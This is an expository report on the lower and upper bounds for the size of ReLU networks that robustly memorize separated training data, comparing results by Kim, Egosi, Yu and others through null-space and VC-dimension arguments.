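# Network size bounds for robustly memorizing separated training data

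## The problem and the quantities that define it

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its labels match those of a collection of examples, the training set. If they match on every example, the network has *memorized* the training set, a term used here without any negative connotation.

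A network that fits its training data perfectly can still be wrong right next to the training points, and trained networks often are. An attacker can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make the network return a wrong label. *Robust memorization* is a stricter requirement than a perfect fit. It rules out such errors near the training points by requiring the network to give the right label at every training point and everywhere within a fixed distance of it. How large must a network be to robustly memorize N labelled points, each a list of d numbers?

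A lower bound on that size applies to every training method, because no method can find weights that do not exist. An upper bound shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them.

### Layers, width, depth and parameters

The results concern feedforward networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function σ(t) = max(0, t). Each hidden layer, meaning every layer before the last, multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and replaces negative entries with zero. Each entry of a hidden layer's output is called a unit. The last layer also applies a weight matrix and a bias but keeps negative values. It outputs a single number, which should equal the label, a whole number from 1 to C.

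Width is the largest number of units in any hidden layer. Depth is the number of layers, the output layer included. (Some authors count only hidden layers, which shifts the depth by one and changes no growth rate.)

The parameter count P is the number of entries in all the weight matrices and bias vectors. A layer that takes m numbers and returns k has (m + 1)k parameters, so a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of three units and one output has 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 13. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) counts every entry, including zeros, because computers usually store the matrices that way. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) counts only the nonzero entries. For one design in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024), the nonzero count grows like Nd and the full count like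 Nd², ignoring logarithmic factors. This report uses P for the full count and "nonzero parameters" for the other.

Nearly all the bounds ignore constant factors. P = O(g) means P grows no faster than g, P = Ω(g) means it grows at least as fast as g, and P = Θ(g) means the two grow at the same rate. A tilde, as in Õ(g), means the bound also ignores logarithmic factors.

### Separation, radius and their ratio

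Which inputs lie within a fixed distance of a given input depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ2 distance between two inputs is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared coordinate differences, and an ℓ2 ball is round. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate, which makes an ℓ∞ ball a cube. If each of the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image changes by 0.1, the new image lies at ℓ∞ distance 0.1 from the old one but at ℓ2 distance 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

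Three quantities then set the problem:

- The separation ε is half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels.
- The robustness radius μ is the distance around each training point within which the label must not change. The inputs within that distance form the point's robustness ball.
- The robustness ratio ρ is μ/ε.

If the closest pair of points with different labels is (0, 0) and (3, 4), their ℓ2 distance is 5 and ε is 2.5. A radius of 1 gives ρ = 0.4. Points that share a label can be arbitrarily close without affecting ε, since their balls can overlap without a conflict between labels.

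The ratio ρ = μ/ε must be below 1. The midpoint of the closest pair with different labels is at distance ε from each point, so if μ > ε, it lies in both balls and the network would have to output two labels there. If μ = ε and the balls exclude their boundaries, they only touch, and a function that jumps at the midpoint could label both correctly. A ReLU network cannot jump, because it is a chain of continuous operations. Its output equals the first label everywhere between the first point and the midpoint, so by continuity it equals that label at the midpoint too. The same argument from the second point gives the second label there, which is a contradiction. The possible range is therefore 0 < ρ < 1, with ρ = 0 as ordinary memorization, where only the points themselves count.

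When ρ is just below 1, the task is still possible, but the network's output must change steeply, because the two nearest balls with different labels are only 2ε(1 − ρ) apart and the output must go from one label to the other within that gap. In the main construction of Yu and colleagues, the number of parameters stays the same as the radius approaches its limit, but the bound on their values grows to infinity.

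Only the ratio ρ matters, because units of measurement are arbitrary. Storing pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every distance by 255, including ε and μ. If a network f works for the original data, then f(x/255) works for the rescaled data, and dividing the first weight matrix of f by 255 gives this new network without changing the parameter count. By the same argument in reverse, a smaller network for the rescaled data would yield an equally small one for the original. A bound in terms of μ alone could therefore not be right, and Kim and colleagues state theirs in terms of ρ.

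### Three conventions in the literature

The main papers measure separation and radius differently, so a reader who compares their thresholds directly will be off by a factor of two or more. In *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) write δ for the full distance between classes and σ for the radius (not the ReLU function, which is also written σ). Yu et al. also use the full distance, but measure it in the ℓ∞ norm.

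| Source | Separation | Radius | Largest radius | ρ in these terms | Size measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ε, half the ℓ2 distance between classes | μ, ℓ2 balls | μ < ε | μ/ε | all parameters |
| Egosi and colleagues | δ, the full ℓ2 distance | σ, balls in any ℓp distance | σ < δ/2 for ℓ2 balls, σ < δ/(2√d) for ℓ∞ balls | 2σ/δ for ℓ2 balls | width and depth |
| Yu and colleagues | λ, the full ℓ∞ distance | μ, ℓ∞ balls | μ < λ/2 | 2μ/λ, in ℓ∞ | nonzero parameters |

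A ratio σ/δ of 0.25 is thus ρ = 0.5, halfway to the limit and not a quarter of the way.

No such fixed factor connects ℓ2 with ℓ∞, since the same dataset can have very different separations in the two norms. The origin and (1, 0, …, 0) are at distance 1 in both, but the origin and (1, 1, …, 1) are at distance 1 in ℓ∞ and √d in ℓ2. Kim and colleagues do derive a one-way guarantee that a network with ℓ2 ratio √d · ρ also has ℓ∞ ratio ρ, because a cube of half-width μ fits inside a round ball of radius μ√d. This requires √d · ρ to be below 1, so for 784 pixels the ℓ∞ ratio must be under 1/28, or about 0.036.

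Two smaller differences are harmless. Some definitions include the boundary of the ball and others exclude it, but a continuous function that is constant inside a ball is also constant on its boundary. The other two papers require the output to equal the label exactly, while Yu and his co-authors round it to the nearest label. A network that outputs the exact labels also passes the rounding test, so constructions for the strict definition work for the lenient one, and impossibility results for the lenient definition hold for the strict one.

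### One architecture for every dataset

An architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of units in each, is large enough if its weights can be chosen to memorize any dataset of N points. The architecture is fixed before the dataset is chosen, and only the weights may then be adapted to the data. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, define ordinary memorization this way. The robust constructions of Kim and colleagues follow the same order, with an architecture that depends on N, d, C and ρ and weights that depend on the data. Their lower bound on the number of parameters P holds under a weaker assumption, that each dataset has some network with at most P parameters, possibly with a different architecture for each dataset.

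The bounds are therefore worst-case, and a particular dataset may need far less. Take a million points on a line, all those at −1 or below with label 1, all those at 1 or above with label 2, and at least one point at each of −1 and 1. Here ε = 1. The function

f(x) = 1 + σ(x + 0.5) − σ(x − 0.5)

equals 1 for every x up to −0.5 and 2 for every x from 0.5 on, so it memorizes all the points with ρ = 0.5. It has two hidden units and seven parameters. Nor does a dataset become hard merely because its labels change often. A deep network of fixed width can output alternating 0s and 1s on the whole numbers from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1 with a depth proportional to m, as Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, notes, because the pattern is regular and layers can fold the line repeatedly. The expensive datasets are those whose labels follow no pattern that the layers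 can exploit. How far real image datasets fall short of the worst case is a separate matter, which depends on measuring them.

### VC dimension and the √N baseline

One can prove that small networks fail on some dataset by counting the labellings that a family of networks can produce. The standard tool is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A family of functions *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points plus or minus, some function in the family has those signs at the points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

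The simplest family is the set of straight lines in the plane, with plus on one side and minus on the other, which is a network with no hidden layer and three parameters. If three points form a triangle, a line can cut off any one corner or leave all three on the same side, and choosing which side is plus gives all eight sign patterns. No set of four points allows every pattern. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, and if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line isolates it. The VC dimension is therefore 3. Yet even three points fail if they lie in a row, because no line gives the middle one a different sign from both its neighbours. A VC dimension of 3 guarantees only that every pattern is possible on some set of three points, whereas memorization has to succeed on every set the problem allows.

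The VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters is at most of order P². *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives a short argument that begins with a network with one input x and two hidden units, whose output is w₃σ(w₁x) + w₄σ(w₂x). When x is fixed and the weights vary, the signs of w₁x and w₂x determine which units are on. The output is then zero, w₃w₁x, w₄w₂x or the sum of the last two, so five polynomial inequalities in the weights determine its sign.

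Fewer than 2 × 3ᵁ inequalities are enough to determine how a ReLU network with U units and P parameters classifies an input. A theorem of Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum bounds the VC dimension by roughly P times the logarithm of the number of inequalities. That logarithm grows linearly with U, so the VC dimension is O(PU). Every unit has its own bias, so U cannot exceed P and the bound is at most O(P²).

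The baseline follows in three lines. An architecture that memorizes every dataset of N points can give some set of N points every pattern of two labels. Its VC dimension is therefore at least N. Since the VC dimension is at most a constant times P², P must be at least a constant times √N:

N ≤ VC dimension = O(P²), hence P = Ω(√N).

Replacing the output f by 2f − 3 turns the labels 1 and 2 into the signs −1 and +1 and changes only the last layer. A robust network labels the centre of each ball correctly, so the same lower bound holds at every ρ.

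For ordinary memorization, the bound is nearly tight. Vardi and colleagues showed that a network of width 12 and depth Õ(√N) can memorize any N suitably separated points with Õ(√N + d) nonzero parameters, by encoding the data in the digits of a few weights and decoding it layer by layer. The d term arises because a network that uses all its inputs needs at least one weight for each. Ignoring that term, constants and logarithmic factors, a million points need about a thousand parameters.

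That figure depends on two conditions, and the first is depth. Bartlett et al. sharpened the VC bound to O(PL log P) for L layers, so a network of depth L needs on the order of N/(L log N) parameters, and a shallow one needs nearly one parameter per point. For points that are not too close together, Yang and Yang built memorizing networks with a range of widths and depths, where width times depth is near √N up to logarithmic factors. Since a fully connected network has about width² × depth parameters, the narrow, deep ones use the fewest parameters.

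The P² bound also assumes that each weight is a real number with unlimited precision. If each weight has only B bits, describing the whole network takes about P(B + log P) bits, so networks of this size can produce all 2ᴺ labellings only if P(B + log P) is at least of order N. With ordinary 32-bit weights, the minimum P is again nearly proportional to N.

The number of parameters needed also depends on how far apart the points are. O(N) parameters always suffice for ordinary memorization, because a network can project the points onto a line on which they stay distinct and then fit a piecewise linear function through the labels. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that any architecture able to memorize every set of N distinct points has at least (N − 1)/2 parameters, so one cannot do much better without assuming some separation. Siegel showed that P must still be at least N/6 if the points lie in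 a ball of radius 1 and may come within e^(−cN) of one another, for a certain constant c. This bound does not follow from VC dimension alone, because a VC dimension of N only requires fitting all labelings of one set of N points, which may be well spaced.

The same limit applies to robust memorization, although the Õ notation hides it. Kim and colleagues state their upper bounds for every dataset with distinct inputs, but at small radii the Õ absorbs the logarithm of the data's overall extent divided by ε. This factor is modest when the extent is a few thousand times the separation. When ε is exponentially small in N, however, the logarithm is of order N, and a bound of Õ(√N) no longer guarantees fewer parameters than points.

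## The smallest first layer that can work

The √N bound limits the total number of parameters but not their arrangement. For ordinary memorization, the networks with the fewest parameters are very narrow and very deep. Many of these cannot memorize robustly, because robust memorization requires a minimum width in the first hidden layer. If that layer is too narrow, adding or widening later layers cannot make up for it.

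### Inputs that the first layer merges

Let the first layer have m units, so its weight matrix W has m rows and d columns. If two inputs x and x′ satisfy Wx = Wx′, the first layer gives the same output for both, so the network gives them the same label. If x lies in the robustness ball of a point with label 1 and x′ in the ball of a point with label 2, that label is wrong for at least one of them.

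Wx equals Wx′ exactly when x − x′ lies in the null space of W, the set of vectors that W maps to zero. Since W has m rows, its null space has dimension at least d − m. As x ranges over the ball around one training point and x′ over the ball around another, x − x′ ranges over a ball of radius 2μ centred at the difference of the two training points. The network can therefore work only if the null space is at distance 2μ or more from the difference of any two training points with different labels.

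In ordinary memorization μ is zero, so the layer's null space only has to avoid finitely many points, each the difference between two data points. Almost any null space does, even when the layer has a single unit. When μ is positive, the null space has to avoid a ball around each of those points. For the closest pair, the ball has radius 2μ and its centre is 2ε from the origin, so the null space must stay outside a cone from the origin with half-angle arcsin(ρ) around the pair's difference. That half-angle is 30 degrees at ρ = 0.5 and nearly 90 degrees when ρ is close to 1.

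We can therefore prove a lower bound on width by finding a dataset whose differences point in so many directions that every subspace of dimension d − m intersects at least one of the cones.

### The origin and the basis vectors

Kim and colleagues prove that, when distances are measured in ℓ2, some dataset of N points requires a first layer of width at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d). For N = d + 1, the dataset consists of the origin, with label 1, and the d standard basis vectors e₁, …, e_d, with label 2. As images, these are one black picture and d pictures that each have a single white pixel.

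Each basis vector is at distance 1 from the origin, so ε = 1/2, μ = ρ/2 and 2μ = ρ. The differences between points in different classes are the basis vectors, up to sign. The null space of W must therefore be at distance at least ρ from every e_j.

An averaging argument shows how far away it can be. Let Z be a (d − m)-dimensional subspace of the null space, and let Q be the orthogonal projection matrix onto Z.

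1. The squared length of the projection of e_j is the j-th diagonal entry of Q, because ‖Qe_j‖² = e_jᵀQe_j for an orthogonal projection.
2. The diagonal entries of Q add up to its trace, and the trace of a projection equals the dimension of the subspace, here d − m.
3. The average of the d squared lengths is thus (d − m)/d, so at least one e_j has a projection of squared length (d − m)/d or more.
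4. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from this e_j to Z is at most 1 − (d − m)/d = m/d.

Some basis vector is therefore within √(m/d) of the null space. Robustness requires a distance of at least ρ, so ρ ≤ √(m/d), which means m ≥ ρ²d.

For 28-by-28 images, d = 784, and with ρ = 0.5 the bound is 0.25 × 784 = 196 units. If the first layer has only 100 units, the null space of W has dimension at least 684 and contains a vector z within √(100/784) ≈ 0.357 of some e_j. The input (e_j + z)/2 is then at most 0.179 from e_j, and the input (e_j − z)/2 is at most 0.179 from the origin. Both distances are less than the robustness radius of 0.25, so the two inputs lie in balls with different labels. Their difference is z, which W maps to zero, so the network gives them the same output whatever its other layers do.

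For this dataset the bound cannot be improved, apart from rounding. If the 784 pixels are divided into 196 blocks of four and each unit sums one block, every basis vector is at distance exactly √(196/784) = 0.5 from the null space, so the layer keeps the two classes' balls apart for every ρ below 0.5. All the difficulty comes from the radius. A single unit that sums all the coordinates separates the training points, since the sum is 0 at the origin and 1 at every basis vector. It also separates their balls as long as ρ < 1/√d, which is 1/28 for these images.

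Other values of N need only small changes. If N − 1 is less than d, the dataset uses N − 1 of the basis vectors, and the same averaging within the space they span gives m ≥ ρ²(N − 1). If N − 1 exceeds d, we add points at 2e₁, 3e₁ and so on, with the same label as the basis vectors. These are at least 2 away from the origin, so ε stays at 1/2 and the bound stays at ρ²d. The same dataset gives the bound for every ratio ρ.

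When N exceeds d, this bound is tight up to logarithmic factors, because Kim and co-authors also build networks whose width matches it to within those factors. The bound also implies a minimum number of parameters, since each unit in a fully connected first layer has d weights.

### Cubes instead of round balls

The same dataset gives the bound ρ² · min(N − 1, d) when the robustness balls are ℓp balls for any p ≥ 2, including ℓ∞ cubes. Its separation is 1/2 in every ℓp distance, and for p ≥ 2 the ℓp ball of radius μ contains the ℓ2 ball of radius μ. A network that is correct on the ℓp balls is therefore also correct on the ℓ2 balls. For p < 2 the ℓp balls are smaller than the ℓ2 balls, and the bound weakens by a factor of d^(2/p − 1). At p = 1 it falls below one unit and rules out no network.

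The requirement is stronger in ℓ∞, as one would expect, because cubes reach much further towards their corners than round balls do. Yu and colleagues showed that when N ≥ d + 1, there are a dataset and a radius below the maximum for which every network narrower than d fails. According to Kim and colleagues, that result covers ρ ≥ 0.8. They extend it by showing that the first layer needs width min(N − 1, d) for every ρ above 1/2, without assuming that N exceeds d.

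The proof is by contradiction. Suppose N = d + 1, ρ > 1/2, and the layer has fewer than d units. Then its null space contains a nonzero vector z. Rescale z so that its largest coordinate in absolute value, the j-th, equals 1. Then z/2 differs from e_j by 1/2 in position j and by at most 1/2 in every other position, so its ℓ∞ distance from e_j is at most 1/2. But robustness requires that distance to be at least 2μ = ρ, which is greater than 1/2, so the layer must have at least d units.

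At ρ = 0.51 in ℓ∞, 28-by-28 images therefore need all 784 units, whereas the ℓ2 bound at the same ratio is 204. The proof cannot work for ρ below 1/2 with this dataset. If the null space is the line through (1, 1, …, 1), every basis vector is at ℓ∞ distance exactly 1/2 from it, so 783 units are enough to keep the cubes apart for any smaller ρ.

Yu and colleagues also prove that for any positive radius, there is a dataset that no network narrower than d can robustly memorize. This dataset must grow as the ratio of radius to separation shrinks. For any fixed dataset size N, Egosi and colleagues construct networks narrower than d that work once the radius is small enough.

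### Covering two spheres

The basis-vector bound stops growing once N passes d + 1, but a larger dataset can block more null spaces. Egosi and colleagues use this to prove a bound that grows with N. For any width m below d, they show, some dataset of N points defeats every network of width m when, in their notation, σ/δ > 2416 · N^(−2/m) in ℓ2. Since ρ = 2σ/δ, this is the condition

ρ > 4832 · N^(−2/m).

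The dataset lies in a subspace of dimension m + 1. A null space of dimension d − m must meet that subspace in at least a line through the origin, because the two dimensions add up to d + 1. So it is enough to block every line through the origin that lies in the (m + 1)-dimensional subspace.

The training points lie on two spheres centred at the origin. The inner sphere has radius r = 2√(με) and the outer sphere has radius r + 2ε, so points on different spheres are at least 2ε apart. Half the training points have label 1 and lie on the inner sphere, close enough together that balls of radius μ around them cover it. The other half have label 2 and lie on the outer sphere, and balls of radius r around them cover that sphere.

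Now take any line in the null space that passes through the origin of the subspace.

1. The line crosses the outer sphere, and the crossing point is within r of some outer training point q.
2. The origin is further than r from q, so the line must cross the surface of the ball of radius r around q. Call the crossing point v. It is at distance exactly r from q.
3. The vector q − v has length r, so it lies on the inner sphere, and hence within μ of some inner training point p.
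4. Since v is in the null space, W(q − v) = Wq.

The first layer therefore maps the training point q and some input in the robustness ball of p to the same output, even though p and q have different labels. The argument doesn't use the balls around the outer points, so the network would fail even if it only had to be robust at the inner points and correct at the outer ones.

The choice of r explains the exponent in the bound. The number of balls needed to cover an m-dimensional sphere grows like the ratio of the sphere's radius to the ball's radius, raised to the m-th power. This ratio is r/μ = 2/√ρ for the inner sphere and 1 + 1/√ρ, which is no larger, for the outer sphere. With a smaller r, the outer sphere would need more balls, and with a larger r, the inner sphere would. The dataset needs on the order of (constant/√ρ)^m points, and solving for ρ gives N^(−2/m).

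The constant 4832 makes the bound weak at realistic sizes. For N = 50,000, the theorem excludes width 1 when ρ exceeds 0.000002 and width 2 when ρ exceeds 0.097. Excluding width 3 would require ρ > 3.6, which is impossible, so the theorem excludes only widths 1 and 2 at this N. At ρ = 0.5, excluding each additional unit of width requires about 98 times as many points.

Part of this weakness comes from how the theorem is stated. The covering estimate in its proof has a constant that depends on the width m and is largest at m = 1, and the theorem uses that largest value for every width. With each width's own constant, the same proof also excludes width 3 for ρ above about 0.21 and width 4 for ρ above about 0.68, still at N = 50,000. The covering estimate is also loose. In the plane, with ρ = 0.5, nine points on the inner circle and eight on the outer one complete both covers, so 17 points are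 enough to rule out a single-unit first layer, while the theorem requires about 100.

### Which bound is stronger

The table compares the bounds for 50,000 images of 784 pixels. Each entry is the smallest first-layer width that the bound does not exclude, using the constants stated in the theorems. The ratio in the last column uses ℓ∞ distances, so it is a different quantity from the ratio in the other columns.

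| ρ | Egosi and colleagues, ℓ2 | Kim and colleagues, ℓ2 | Kim and colleagues, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 196 | 196 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 283 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 636 | 784 |

In ℓ2, the sphere-covering bound is stronger only when ρ is below 1/√784 ≈ 0.036, where ρ²d is less than one unit. The two bounds are equal between 0.036 and about 0.05. Above that, the basis-vector bound is stronger, and the gap soon becomes very large. For other datasets, the basis-vector bound starts to rule out some first-layer widths at ρ = 1/√min(N − 1, d).

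But when d is small and N is enormous, the two spheres require more units than the basis vectors. With d = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the basis vectors require only three units for any N, while the two spheres require all ten once N exceeds roughly 10¹⁸.

The sphere-covering bound is useful mainly because it implies that no fixed width below d can maintain a fixed ratio ρ as N grows. The width-12 networks of Vardi and colleagues, which are nearly optimal for ordinary memorization, therefore cannot be robust in general. At ρ = 0.5, proving this with the sphere-covering bound alone takes more than 8 × 10²³ points. The basis vectors prove it with 50 points in 49 dimensions, because 0.25 × 49 is more than 12.

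Egosi and colleagues showed that every dataset has a suitable linear map to m dimensions if ρ is below a constant times √(m/d) · N^(−2/m). Their lower bound lacks the factor √(m/d), and they asked whether the allowed radius has to depend on d. The basis vectors show that it does, at least when N is greater than d, because that dataset has no such map once ρ exceeds √(m/d). It is still unclear whether the two factors have to multiply, or whether a radius below the smaller of them would be enough. When m is a constant multiple of log N, the factor N^(−2/m) is a constant, so the two conditions agree up to a constant factor.

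### Networks with a single hidden layer

All these bounds allow networks of any depth. A network with only one hidden layer, which this report counts as depth 2, may have to be much wider. For ordinary memorization, N units in that layer are enough for any N points. Yu and colleagues prove that N units are not enough for robust memorization. If there are at least five labels and more than nine points, there is a dataset and a radius below the maximum at which no depth-2 network of width N can robustly memorize it. For 50,000 points, a single hidden layer that works for every dataset must therefore have more than 50,000 units, though the result does not establish how many more. Deeper networks can work with a width proportional to d.

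They also show that depth-2 networks of unlimited width can robustly memorize any dataset. This follows from the universal approximation theorem, which says that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. An approximation is enough for Yu et al. because they round the output. If the output must equal the label exactly, some datasets cannot be robustly memorized at any width.

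Seven points in the plane show why. Put one point with label 1 at the centre of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1, and a point with label 2 at each corner. Each hidden unit bends the network's output along a straight line, and with no further layers, only another unit with the same line can cancel the bend. So if the output is constant on every ball, no bend can cross a ball. But any line with some of the seven points on each side passes within 0.434 of at least one of them, which is less than the balls' radius when ρ is above 0.87. No bend can then separate the balls, so the output is a single linear function on all seven. Since that function is constant on one ball, it is constant everywhere, and the network gives all seven points the same output despite their different labels. Yu and co-authors show that a few extra layers can do the rounding inside the network and turn a rounded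 fit into an exact one.

### Convolutional first layers

The null-space argument depends on the rank of W, which is its number of linearly independent rows, so the bounds above are bounds on rank. They also bound width, because a fully connected layer of m units has rank at most m. Adding units without raising the rank does not help, so a layer with 500 units but rank 100 fails wherever a layer of 100 units would.

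A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at many positions of an image. It is still a linear map followed by a ReLU, so the argument applies, but it can have a high rank with few parameters. For example, a single 3-by-3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, with zeros added around the image's edge, copies the image if its central weight is 1 and the others are 0. The layer's matrix then has the full rank of 784, although the layer has only nine weights and one bias. It meets every bound in this section, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The bounds therefore don't restrict the number of filters, and a wide first layer doesn't imply a large parameter count in convolutional networks.

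The rank becomes a restriction when the layer also shrinks the image. A 28-by-28 image has 49 non-overlapping 4-by-4 patches. If the filters cover these patches, c filters give a rank of at most 49c, so the ℓ2 bound of 196 at ρ = 0.5 requires at least four filters. Four filters have 68 parameters, compared with 153,860 for a fully connected layer of 196 units. In ℓ∞ with ρ above 1/2, the bound of 784 requires 16 filters, as many as a patch has pixels.

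Any linear step before the first ReLU counts as part of the first layer. If a network begins by averaging 2-by-2 blocks of pixels, its first map has rank at most 196, and it must fail on the basis-vector dataset for every ℓ2 ratio above 0.5. The common practice of reducing the data to its leading principal components has the same effect. The basis-vector dataset consists of single white pixels on black, which is about the worst case for averaging, and photographs may lose much less. A connection that carries the raw input past the first layer to a later one removes the restriction, because two inputs that the first layer merges still differ at the later layer.

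## The smallest parameter count that can work

The minimum width of the first layer implies a minimum number of parameters, but this parameter bound stops growing once N exceeds d. The VC dimension, which already gives the √N bound for ordinary memorization, can give a bound that keeps growing with N. The robustness balls can contain many points outside the training set, and by moving the balls, we can force the network to produce every labelling of a set of many more than N points.

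### From N points to Nd/2

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that any family of functions that can robustly fit every labelling of N separated points has a VC dimension of at least Nd/2. They place N/2 tiny clusters far apart, each made up of the d points c + ηe_j, where c is the cluster's centre, e_j is the j-th basis vector and η is very small. For any labelling of a cluster, some hyperplane through c separates the plus points from the minus points. They put one robustness ball on each side of this hyperplane, almost touching it. If the cluster is small enough, the balls' surfaces are nearly flat at its scale, so one ball covers all the plus points and the other covers all the minus points. Robustly fitting the two ball centres therefore fixes the labels of all d points in the cluster, so N training points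 fix Nd/2 labels.

By comparison, a known four-layer network fits any N points in the ordinary sense with O(N) parameters and has a VC dimension of only O(N log N). When d is much larger than log N, this network cannot be robust for every dataset.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, combined this result with the bound of order P² on the VC dimension and obtained P = Ω(√(Nd)). Their theorem puts no condition on the radius but needs one, because at radius zero it would contradict the result of Vardi and colleagues, whose networks memorize well-separated points with Õ(√N + d) nonzero parameters. The proof works only if the two balls at each cluster nearly touch, so ρ must be close to 1, but neither paper specifies how close.

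### Two training points that determine k labels

Kim and colleagues worked out how many labels two training points determine at each ρ. Choose k ≤ d, and let s be a vector whose first k coordinates are each ±1 and whose other coordinates are zero. Put a training point with label 2 at s and one with label 1 at −s.

1. The two points are 2√k apart, so ε = √k and the robustness radius is μ = ρ√k.
2. Take a basis vector e_j with j ≤ k, and suppose the j-th coordinate of s is +1. Then s − e_j is zero in position j and ±1 in k − 1 other positions, so e_j is at distance √(k − 1) from s.
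3. If the j-th coordinate of s is −1, the same calculation shows that e_j is at distance √(k − 1) from −s.
4. The balls reach that far if ρ√k ≥ √(k − 1), which means ρ ≥ √(1 − 1/k).

The network must therefore output 2 at e_j if the j-th coordinate of s is +1, and 1 if that coordinate is −1. (When ρ equals √(1 − 1/k), e_j is on the boundary of the ball and has the right label by continuity.) Since s can be any of the 2ᵏ sign patterns, the networks shatter the k basis vectors, even though each dataset has only two points.

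The full dataset has N/2 such pairs, far apart, each with its own sign pattern. Kim and colleagues leave a distance of 2d² between neighbouring pairs, so the closest points with different labels are still s and −s within one pair, and ε stays at √k. Together the N training points determine kN/2 labels. The largest k that ρ allows is 1/(1 − ρ²), rounded down. For ρ up to √(1 − 1/d), where k reaches d, this gives

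VC dimension ≥ k⌊N/2⌋, hence P = Ω(√(N/(1 − ρ²))).

At ρ = 0.9, 1/(1 − 0.81) is about 5.26, so k = 5. Then ε = √5 ≈ 2.236, and the radius is 0.9 × 2.236 ≈ 2.012. If s begins (1, −1, 1, 1, −1), then e₁ is at distance 2 from s, just inside the ball around s, and at distance √8 ≈ 2.83 from −s, while e₂ is at distance 2 from −s. Six basis vectors would require ρ ≥ √(5/6) ≈ 0.913.

The 50,000 training points form 25,000 pairs, so at ρ = 0.9 the networks shatter 125,000 points, 2.5 times as many as for ordinary memorization. The bound on P is the square root of the number of shattered points, so it rises by a factor of only 1.6. The table gives the same calculation at other ratios for images of 784 pixels.

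| ρ | k | Shattered points for N = 50,000 | Bound on P relative to ordinary memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 50,000 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 125,000 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 250,000 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1,250,000 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 12,500,000 | 16 |
| 0.9994 | 784 | 19,600,000 | 20 |

Below ρ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816, k is at most 2 and the pairs determine at most N labels, which is no improvement on ordinary memorization. So this argument does not show that a moderate ρ requires extra parameters. Most of the increase comes when the balls nearly touch.

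The proof by Gao and colleagues uses essentially the same arrangement at a less favourable scale. If the training points are at ts and −ts for some number t, the balls cover the right basis vectors when ρ² ≥ 1 − (2t − 1)/(kt²). The right-hand side is smallest at t = 1, which Kim and colleagues use. As t grows, the cluster becomes tiny compared with the balls and the required ratio approaches 1.

### Why the argument stops at √(Nd)

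At ρ = √(1 − 1/d) the construction uses all d basis vectors, and a larger ρ adds nothing. Kim and colleagues point out that their construction cannot use two training points to shatter more than about d points. The same limit applies to any placement of two disjoint balls. A hyperplane can separate the balls, so hyperplanes can produce every labelling that the balls determine, and hyperplanes in d dimensions shatter at most d + 1 points.

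Groups of more than two balls don't help much either. Suppose that for every labelling of some set, we can find N training points whose balls cover the set with the right labels. The plus points are then exactly the points of the set that lie in a union of at most N balls. By a standard result, unions of N balls in d dimensions have a VC dimension of O(Nd log N), so the set has at most that many points. Covering a shattered set with balls therefore cannot prove that robustness needs many more than √(Nd) parameters at unlimited depth. Such a proof must use another method, such as the null-space argument for the first layer.

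The bound also depends on the shape of the balls. For ℓp balls with finite p, Kim and colleagues prove the bound √(N/(1 − ρᵖ)) for ratios ρ up to the value at which k reaches d. At a fixed ρ, this bound approaches √N as p grows, and they give no version for ℓ∞. Li and colleagues' theorem includes ℓ∞, but its proof relies on a construction by Gao and colleagues that uses Euclidean balls.

Pairs of cubes are much weaker than pairs of round balls. Two disjoint cubes of the same size have a gap between them in at least one coordinate, so a threshold on that coordinate separates them. Thresholds on single coordinates can produce at most 2(n − 1)d + 2 labellings of n points. For d = 784 this is less than 2ⁿ once n reaches 15, so two cubes determine at most 14 labels in this way, compared with 784 for two balls.

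### Networks of fixed depth or fixed precision

At a fixed depth the requirement is higher, because the VC dimension of a network with L layers is only O(PL log P), by the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. Since a robust architecture shatters about N · min{1/(1 − ρ²), d} points, up to a constant,

P log P = Ω(N · min{1/(1 − ρ²), d}/L).

If L is fixed and ρ is at least √(1 − 1/d), the required number of parameters is only a logarithmic factor below Nd. The training inputs consist of Nd numbers, so a shallow robust network needs nearly one parameter for each of them. Ordinary memorization needs only O(N) parameters at a fixed depth, so requiring robustness near the maximum radius multiplies the required parameter count by almost d.

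Li and colleagues asked whether some networks reach their lower bound of √(Nd) parameters. No network of fixed depth can reach it when the ratio is close to 1. Their construction, which covers ratios below 1/2, has Õ(Nd) nonzero parameters.

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues has explicit constants, so it gives numerical bounds. For a million images of 784 pixels, a depth of 3 and ρ = 0.9994, the architecture must shatter 392 million points, which requires at least about 4.1 million parameters. At ρ = 0.9 it must shatter only 2.5 million points, which requires at least about 34,000 parameters. If the depth is unlimited, the bound at ρ = 0.9994 is only of order √392,000,000, or about 20,000 parameters.

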